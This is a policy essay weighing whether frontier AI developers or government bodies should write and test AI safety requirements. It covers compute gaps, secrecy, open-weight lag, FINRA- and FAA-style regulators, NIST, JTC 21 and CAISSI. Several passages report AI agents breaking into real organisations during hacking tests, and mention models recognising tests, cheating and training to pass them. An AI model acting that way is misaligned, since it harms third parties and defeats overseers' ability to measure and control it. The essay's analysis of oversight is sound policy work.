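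Universities are furthest behind in computing power. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* notes that Meta announced the same week that it would buy 350,000, more than a thousand times as many. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. The comparison with Princeton somewhat overstates the gap, since a company also uses its chips to serve customers and a single university is not the whole of academia, but the gap would still be large after a generous allowance for both.

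The gap between universities and the leading companies has probably grown. OpenAI's computing power increased about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. But most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies, according to the same essay, and some of it belongs to governments. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes American universities as considerably less well equipped than both the national laboratories and industry.

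*Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 researchers and found them more concerned about shortages of talent and data than of computing power, with few differences between academia and industry. Perhaps researchers choose projects that fit the computing power they have and stop thinking about the others. But a good deal of safety research, such as designing a test or attacking a safeguard, doesn't require training a frontier model, so the shortage of computing power limits outsiders' ability to build these models more than their ability to study them.

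### Why a published paper is not enough

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025.

Some secrecy also protects the public. Anyone who steals a model's parameters has the model, so a developer should not publish the details of how it guards them. A full report on a biological weapons test might have to list the questions the model helped with most, which is roughly what an attacker would want to know.

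Security researchers have argued for decades about whether secrecy makes systems safer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because attackers can still find the weakness and designers feel safer than they are. The usual compromise in software, coordinated disclosure, is to publish a flaw only after the maker has had time to repair it. AI developers could handle many flaws the same way, but this works only when a repair is possible. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and no software update will make a dangerous laboratory method safe to publish.

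Danger doesn't explain all of the secrecy, however. Of the thirteen companies in the transparency index, only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, and such a list seems of little use to an attacker. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one cares about transparency. IBM's score of 95 partly supports this, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so OpenAI might lose more than IBM did by publishing as much.

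Most readers couldn't repeat frontier AI work even if a paper described it candidly. Anyone who doubted the attack on SIKE, by contrast, could run it on an ordinary computer. Repeating the training of a frontier model would require its data and code as well as an enormous computing cluster. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their largest models. Outsiders can estimate the total computing power from the hardware involved, but they can't reconstruct a training method from that estimate.

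The same applies to many safety results. A reader can judge whether a developer's test was sensible, but without the same model version, prompts and surrounding software, they have to trust the developer's numbers.

### How quickly knowledge spreads

Secrets about how to build capable models don't seem to last nearly as long as IBM's secret about DES. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

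Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported that it had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are private, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month lag would become seven or eight months. But the post also warns that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model perform worse than it should, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

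Either way, outsiders can usually get a model about as capable as today's best closed one within a year. This helps standard-setters, whose staff can practise their tests on an open-weight model, examine its internals, and remove its safeguards to see how it behaves, without a developer's permission.

Teams that match the abilities of a leading model don't learn what its developer knows about safety. Epoch's index measures how well a model does on tests of ability, and two models with the same score can behave differently when a user asks for help with a crime, or when an agent finds a way to cheat. Companies train their models on different data and correct them in different ways, so a flaw in one may be absent from another. Some of a closed model's protection also lies outside its parameters. It may come from separate filters and from staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and a team that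 matches the model's abilities has no reason to know how well these measures work.

Developers of open-weight models don't necessarily publish much about safety either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most influential of them in the 2025 index, averaged 30 points out of 100. Alibaba earned none of the points for disclosure about risks, and DeepSeek and Meta each earned a fifth of them. Anyone could download their models, but users would have had to do most of the safety testing themselves.

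There is no good estimate of the lag in safety knowledge, and it may not always be longer than four months. Academics who have spent a year closely studying an open-weight model may understand parts of it better than its developer does. But when a danger comes with a new level of ability, the leading developers can study it first. A standard-setter that waited for a comparable open-weight model would begin only after people had been using the closed one for some time.

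### What the developers do not know

The discussion so far concerns knowledge that somebody has. Rost distinguishes secrecy, which disclosure can end, from a kind of opacity that remains after disclosure. His example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind it treats the method as a trade secret, but any trained statistician could assess the program if a court forced the company to hand it over. Disclosing a frontier model would still leave both the developer and the recipient unsure how it would behave in a situation that nobody had tested.

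Developers admit as much about specific dangers. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a developer's tests and a model's risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore had to judge how much help is too much. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of danger, for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September. OpenAI had built Astra and had full access to it, but was unsure for more than three weeks how dangerous it was.

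The incidents of that summer revealed more basic gaps. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before the people running the test did, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

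Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so its staff were wrong about both their own test setup and what the models would do in it.

More testing would fill some of these gaps, but probably not all. One reason is that models can recognise a test. Another, which Kwon and Casper point out, is that several models working together can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, and a careful evaluation of one agent might not have predicted it.

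An adviser from a developer can't supply knowledge that the developer lacks. If an official had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had stayed inside their test, the company could have answered in good faith and been wrong.

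## The view that developers should help write the requirements

Developers may be unsure what their models will do, but they still know more about them than officials do, so on one view they should help write the requirements. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in detail for leaving much of the work to private standards bodies, where companies, academics and civil society groups negotiate voluntary standards, as they have for much of the internet. They call this approach "second-best" because they think no real institution can meet the ideal of being expert, quick and democratically accountable at once.

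Supporters of this view point first to developers' expertise. People who build and run a model see it fail and learn which repairs help, so they can tell a standards body "what works in practice versus what merely sounds good in theory". Governments struggle to hire such people, since new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in industry. A few generalists would not be enough, because a medical system and a self-driving car fail in different ways. Mueller and Yoo doubt that agencies will ever match the knowledge spread across the private sector.

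Rules that officials write alone may also go out of date. The European Union spent more than a year on a draft AI Act written for systems with a single purpose. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft. The final Act and a California bill, SB 1047, both based extra duties for developers on the amount of computation used to train a model, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the Act and 10^26 in the bill. A few months after California's governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation. Developers who were already working on ways to train models with less computation could have warned lawmakers that the thresholds might not last.

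Companies may also follow a rule more seriously if they helped write it. A company that thinks a rule is pointless can do the paperwork and change nothing else. But this argument doesn't explain why a company would adopt a voluntary standard that costs it money. Mueller and Yoo answer that companies fear lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation if they do too little. The threat of regulation is weaker when a government has said it doesn't want to regulate. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although it says it will enforce existing laws strictly.

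Mueller and Yoo take one of their examples from cryptography. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the authorities recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T published serious flaws in the scheme. Few people used the chip, and the government soon gave it up. Mueller and Yoo think this shows how badly governments choose technical standards. But Blaze found the flaws by experimenting with a device that used the standard, not by helping to write it, so the example supports outside testing at least as well as it supports industry drafting.

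The argument from expertise is strongest for choosing tests, though it has limits even there. Mueller and Yoo find it "difficult to imagine these actors being caught off guard" by advances the developers themselves produce. But OpenAI later took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### Proposals in 2026

The heads of the three leading American developers disagreed that summer about how much of the work to leave to industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for something closer to the international governance of nuclear technology. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed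 a body in which industry would have a large role.

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis explains how an AI version would work. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to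 pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Hassabis would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. At first it would consult the developers as it developed its tests. Later it should be able to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

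Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a version of the idea, an independent regulator with industry input. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would keep such a body at a distance from politicians, preferring independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

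The administration obtained a looser arrangement than FINRA that autumn. On 29 September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor to check them as well, and a board committee to read the audits. In December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So the developers would write these standards themselves and choose who checks their compliance.

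### Who sits at the table

Companies already help write AI standards in several places, but how much control they have varies widely. NIST's AI consortium is the easiest to join. It began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, when NIST had admitted more than 200 of the more than 600 organisations that had applied. By March 2026 it had over 290 members, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), and NIST renamed and expanded it that May. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members.

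An organisation applies by telling NIST what expertise, products, data or models it can contribute. NIST takes complete applications in the order they arrive, and each new member signs a research agreement. Members work with NIST staff in task groups, including ones on testing and evaluation and on chemical and biological security. Small nonprofits can join, but a developer can more easily spare several specialists for months. Choosing members by order of arrival also doesn't balance developers against everyone else. NIST can decide on its own who takes part in research that bears on national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

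NIST controls what it publishes under its own name, so it can ignore a member's suggestion. It gives up that control over its "zero drafts", which ExecutiveGov describes as early texts that NIST prepares with outside help and passes to private standards bodies. The members of those bodies can then rewrite the text, and they decide whether to adopt it. Federal agencies could still end up using the result, because a 1995 law directs them to use private consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

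The Frontier Model Forum is far more exclusive, because only companies that build frontier models can join. In effect, a company must be able to pay for training one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members fund and govern it. Its staff write reports on topics such as how to test for dangerous abilities, drawing on discussions among the members' experts. Nobody outside the Forum has a vote, and no public body has to approve the reports.

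The Forum has no authority, but it brings together people who would be hard for a standard-setter to replace. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about threats, weaknesses in their models, and worrying new capabilities. Rivals might therefore spot a mistake in one company's test that nobody else could see, while outsiders learn only what the Forum chooses to publish.

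Europe has a more formal process. The AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and a committee known as JTC 21 turns them into detailed standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The process has five main steps:

1. The European Commission requests standards on particular topics, such as risk management and human oversight.
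2. Experts whom the national bodies have nominated draft a text in working groups and try to reach consensus.
3. The national bodies consult people at home, comment on the draft and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more.
4. The Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. If it does, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers.

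Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. It found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each. The committee doesn't pay its experts, so an employer usually has to cover their time and travel. The EU funds some groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, and they can attend and comment but can't vote.

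The committee's record is also relevant to the claim that private bodies work faster. JTC 21 missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards bodies often recreate the procedures that slow governments down, because those procedures make the result fairer. JTC 21 is only indirect evidence about frontier AI, because the EU has dealt with the most capable general-purpose models mainly through a separate code of practice.

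### Evidence of capture

Critics of this view say that developers will write lenient rules for themselves. An adviser can mislead without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a developer recommends a short written exam to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but doesn't mention that the model does much better when it can search the web and work for several hours. Officials who have never tested the model that way would have no reason to object. Mueller and Yoo accept that technical complexity makes this kind of misleading advice harder for other participants to detect. They also note that large companies employ full-time standards staff who can respond to every proposal.

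There is some evidence of such influence over AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. These interviews collected informed opinions, and can't show how much any rule changed because of companies' influence.

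In 2023, TIME magazine published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Earlier drafts of the AI Act had suggested treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, and lawmakers later dropped that approach. Other companies had lobbied for the same change, and some officials may have agreed with it on its merits, so we can't tell how much difference OpenAI's document made.

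Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for JTC 21 show who took part, but a company employee who takes part can still argue for a strict standard. None of this evidence traces a weak clause in an AI safety standard to the company that wanted it. Tracing one would be difficult because a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them, and enough technical knowledge to see which changes mattered.

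Two papers draw on the longer record of financial regulation. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an AI body that relied on developers' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which got their income from the companies whose debt they rated. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

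Mueller and Yoo reply that government rules are open to the same influence. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. This is a fair answer to the idea that keeping companies off the committee will keep them out of the process, but it doesn't show that giving them a vote is harmless.

### Replies to the objection

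Supporters suggest several protections against capture. The "assess and reject" rule that NIST's advisers set out in 2014 is a useful test of them.

Open records are the simplest protection. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's basic standards, debates them on mailing lists that anyone can join and has traditionally wanted to see a proposal working before approving it, so outsiders could read the arguments and try the software. An open debate about a threshold for biological risk would be less useful if the evidence was a developer's private test results. Outsiders would know who proposed the threshold and why, but couldn't check whether the results supported it. Open records therefore satisfy the rule only if the developer also discloses enough evidence for someone independent to assess.

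Voting rules can stop companies from getting their way by outnumbering everyone else. Standards bodies usually define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important group, which leaves room for judgement. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society has 15% of the seats and most of its members object to a proposal. The proposal might still pass if nearly everyone else agreed and had genuinely tried to answer the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each group, which would give civil society a veto.

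People who hold a veto can reject advice but may be unable to tell good advice from bad. They could block a sound test out of suspicion or approve the misleading exam. A majority on the board has the same weakness. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but Kat Duffy, the third member of Nguyen's team, warns in Klonick and colleagues that public and industry members may have similar incentives. Nguyen adds that developers have hired most of the people who could audit them and then complain about the lack of competent auditors.

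Rivalry between companies helps more in assessing proposed requirements, because competitors have the knowledge that officials lack. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the businesses that build on their models have different interests. If a developer of closed models proposed a requirement that would prevent open-weight releases, Meta or Nvidia would have the motive and the staff to find fault with it. NIST's advisers benefited in a similar way when they published separate findings by experts from competing firms.

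Relying on rivalry between the companies works only where they disagree. All developers would probably prefer a lower bar, a later deadline and less disclosure, and none gains much by exposing a weakness in a test that its own model also needs to pass. On such points, a standard-setter can't count on rivalry to meet the rule. Mueller and Yoo write about the whole AI industry, which has thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a shared interest is more likely and an expert dissenter is harder to find.

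The remaining protection is to let companies draft while a public body keeps the final decision. In Europe the Commission can reject a standard by refusing to cite it, and the AI Act lets it write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate ones. To judge whether a draft is adequate, the Commission needs its own staff or consultants who don't depend on the companies concerned. NIST is in a similar position with its consortium, as long as it publishes the result itself. The accord of September 2026 has none of this protection, because no public body has to approve the companies' internal standards.

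FINRA's arrangement satisfies the rule better than its board's makeup suggests, because the SEC can inspect brokers' records and employs lawyers and economists who know the business. An AI body would need an equally capable supervisor, but Hassabis says only that it would be "federally overseen". While the body relied on developers to help design its tests, it would have trouble assessing their advice. It could meet the rule later if it learned to write its own tests and the developers funding it kept paying after it failed one of their models.

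Nguyen and colleagues would make that dependence less dangerous by dividing up the work. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment and lend engineers to build it. They would not pay for the specifications, the documents that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and other institutions would carry out the evaluations. Any agreement would tie several years of funding to access to the models, including those used only internally, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Tabassi, in Klonick and colleagues, points out a problem that would remain under any of these arrangements. When a model has to pass a test before release, developers start training for it, and a developer that knows the threshold can wait to submit its model until it is sure to pass.

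## The view that government should build its own expertise

Hassabis's industry-funded body would need a public supervisor able to judge its tests, so even a plan that relies on developers requires some expertise in government. People who hold the second view would build that expertise first, in a public body with enough specialists of its own to check what developers tell it. Most of them also want that body to test the models.

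### Why a small staff might be enough

Judging advice about a frontier model takes far fewer people than building the model. Suppose a developer recommends a short written exam that does not show how much web search helps its model. An official who had tested a few models with search tools would probably ask about the effect of search. If she had access to the model, she could run a longer test and compare the results.

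Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives another example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, and a tester who checks only the final booking will miss it. A developer might therefore report a high success rate in good faith. A specialist would know to ask for the full record of the agent's steps.

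Government also knows things about weapons that developers can't easily learn. Much of nuclear weapon design is secret by law, so a company can't simply look up which questions about it are dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic described working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists listed signs that a conversation was becoming dangerous, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for its models. Private testing firms lack this knowledge too. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

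Britain showed that a government can hire specialists quickly. In 2023 it set up a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. When he arrived in June, the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. By the taskforce's count, its researchers had a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI by early September and 150 by the end of October. These totals can overstate how many people were hired, because a few senior researchers can account for most of the years. But the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and by 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it had more than 100 technical staff.

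Britain had some advantages that other governments may lack. Google DeepMind is based in London, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as having leading AI talent in industry, universities and government. It also points out that Britain set up its institute without regulating frontier AI development, and proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems.

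### Amodei's aviation model

The best-known proposal for such a regulator in the United States came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he doubted that lawmakers could keep up at their usual pace.

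Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research itself. According to Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*, either a government agency or an accredited independent body could run the tests. Government would decide how to respond to the results, and could block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted to confine that power to the four dangers, with protections against "political favouritism or arbitrary decisions", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI models regulated like airplanes*.

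Amodei went further in an essay of 30 November. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary, reports that he now wanted government bodies to carry out mandatory tests, including of how well companies protect their models from theft. Under his proposal, government could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which would close a gap in the laws that Kwon and Casper studied. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

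David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until that March, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the office that issues driving licences in many American states and is known for long queues. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks's worry has some force if the regulator is short of staff, because developers would then wait for officials who may not understand their models. That is a reason to hire more specialists as well as a reason to have no regulator.

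Amodei's company could benefit from his proposal. A costly certification would probably burden a small competitor more than Anthropic, and a federal regime might spare all developers from dealing with fifty states. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had described the proposal's legal structure, especially the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the bodies that would assess models. Policymakers would have to create most of these. A regulator that couldn't do so would have to take its tests from the developers, even if it had the power to halt the use of every model in the country.

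### Three public bodies compared

Three public bodies already test frontier models or have the power to do so. CAISSI and UK AISI primarily do testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2026 the Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
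|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | Reportedly €46.5 million to set it up in 2024, from existing Commission programmes |
| Staff | Few enough for the Associated Press to call it "tiny" | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Pay for specialists (a new AI PhD can earn up to $800,000 in industry) | Up to just under $200,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Up to about £145,000 | European Commission scales, often on temporary contracts |
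| Power to demand access to a model | None | None | Yes, with fines, since August 2026 |
| Freedom to publish test results | White House officials told it to stop in June 2026 | Publishes research and some results, and withholds sensitive details | May publish, but must protect trade secrets |

The top salaries at CAISSI and UK AISI are worth roughly the same, so Britain does not seem to have built its larger staff by paying each person much more. It had more money in total and could offer researchers many capable colleagues. CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about 12 people at $800,000 each. At a more realistic $300,000 per person for salary and overheads, it would pay for about 33, with nothing left for computing power.

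The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model's programming interface or source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office's staff can use them.

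A testing centre for frontier AI may need to be a good deal larger than NIST's cryptography group to be equally independent. NIST's 2022 report explaining its first choice of post-quantum algorithms had about fifteen authors, who were only part of that group. A team of that size could judge dozens of candidates because outsiders published attacks, as they did on Rainbow and SIKE, and NIST's staff had only to check the work. CAISI's staff have to find many of a model's weaknesses themselves, and few outsiders can repeat their tests on a model that its developer has not released.

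### CAISSI's record

CAISI has had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. Early on, the Trump administration gave the centre seventeen tasks in its AI Action Plan, from research on AI security to analysis of global competition, according to NIST. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

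In April Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, became its director, but the White House made him resign within a week. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

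On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that the following week officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Officials also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements.

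The Journal's unnamed sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and his allies wanted security officials to have more say, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memo that the White House published around the same time discussed threats from AI and mentioned security officials but not the centre. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of the centre's tests.

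That June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to block Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Fall took part in talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban after saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. The government could therefore stop a release, but the centre that tested models had no such power of its own.

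Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government, and left the centre off the list of participants (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports.

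In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. On 12 October CNA relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

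Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director. The halt on publishing assessments, which officials had tied to the executive order in June, had lasted about five months. NIST still issued general guidance on incidents and on how to measure uplift, but outsiders could no longer read the centre's findings on particular models.

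### Hiring people from the developers

Burns's removal illustrates a difficulty for any public body that wants contributory expertise in frontier AI. Most people with that expertise gained it at a developer, because developers have the models. In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

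Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still hold shares in it or hope to return, which gives them a reason to go easy on its model, or at least to avoid annoying its managers. Others may be too harsh because they left after a quarrel or want to prove their independence. Even an evaluator with no money at stake may have adopted the company's view of the risks, and this bias is the hardest to detect because the evaluator may not notice it.

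The White House may not have removed Burns out of concern for independence. Some officials thought it acted because of its feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. Removing an expert for that reason would be close to the kind of political favouritism that Amodei wanted to guard against. If the White House was instead concerned about independence, it applied a rule that would exclude a large share of the best candidates.

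Fall's appointment illustrates how such a rule might exclude people with experience of building or testing frontier models. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of managing government research, but his published career includes no work for an AI developer and no building or testing of frontier models. A director can leave the technical work to others, and interactional expertise may be enough for someone who mainly has to ask good questions. But a centre that applied the same rule to its evaluators would have trouble finding people who could get the best performance out of a model.

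The danger is smaller when staff come from different institutions. An evaluator from Anthropic who was too generous to Claude would have to convince colleagues from OpenAI, universities and the weapons laboratories. But this requires a large enough staff, and a centre with $10 million a year may have only one person who understands a given test.

### Testing in secret

Expert officials can keep government from depending on developers, but their expertise may not make a requirement credible to others. Suppose CAISSI's staff examine a developer's proposed test for biological risk, find it too easy, and insist on a harder one. They haven't relied on the developer's judgment, but if they can't publish what they found, other specialists can't tell whether the harder test is sound, or whether the staff insisted on it at all. Those specialists would have to trust the centre much as users of DES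 had to trust the Bureau of Standards about the S-boxes.

The block on Anthropic's models raised the same problem. The administration cited national security and may have had good reasons, but it was also in a dispute with the company. Outsiders could not judge whether security concerns or the dispute had led to the ban without some account of what government testers had found, and officials had just told the main civilian testers to stop publishing.

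Moving model testing to security agencies would make publication even less likely. These agencies know the most about some threats and can handle classified evidence, which is a good reason to involve them. But they normally work in secret, and they may have interests of their own. The NSA, for example, might value a model's hacking ability for operations against foreign networks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

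Some of the people the Associated Press interviewed thought the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre had been short of both at the Commerce Department. But if it gained money this way, it would also have more to lose by reporting something the president didn't want to hear.

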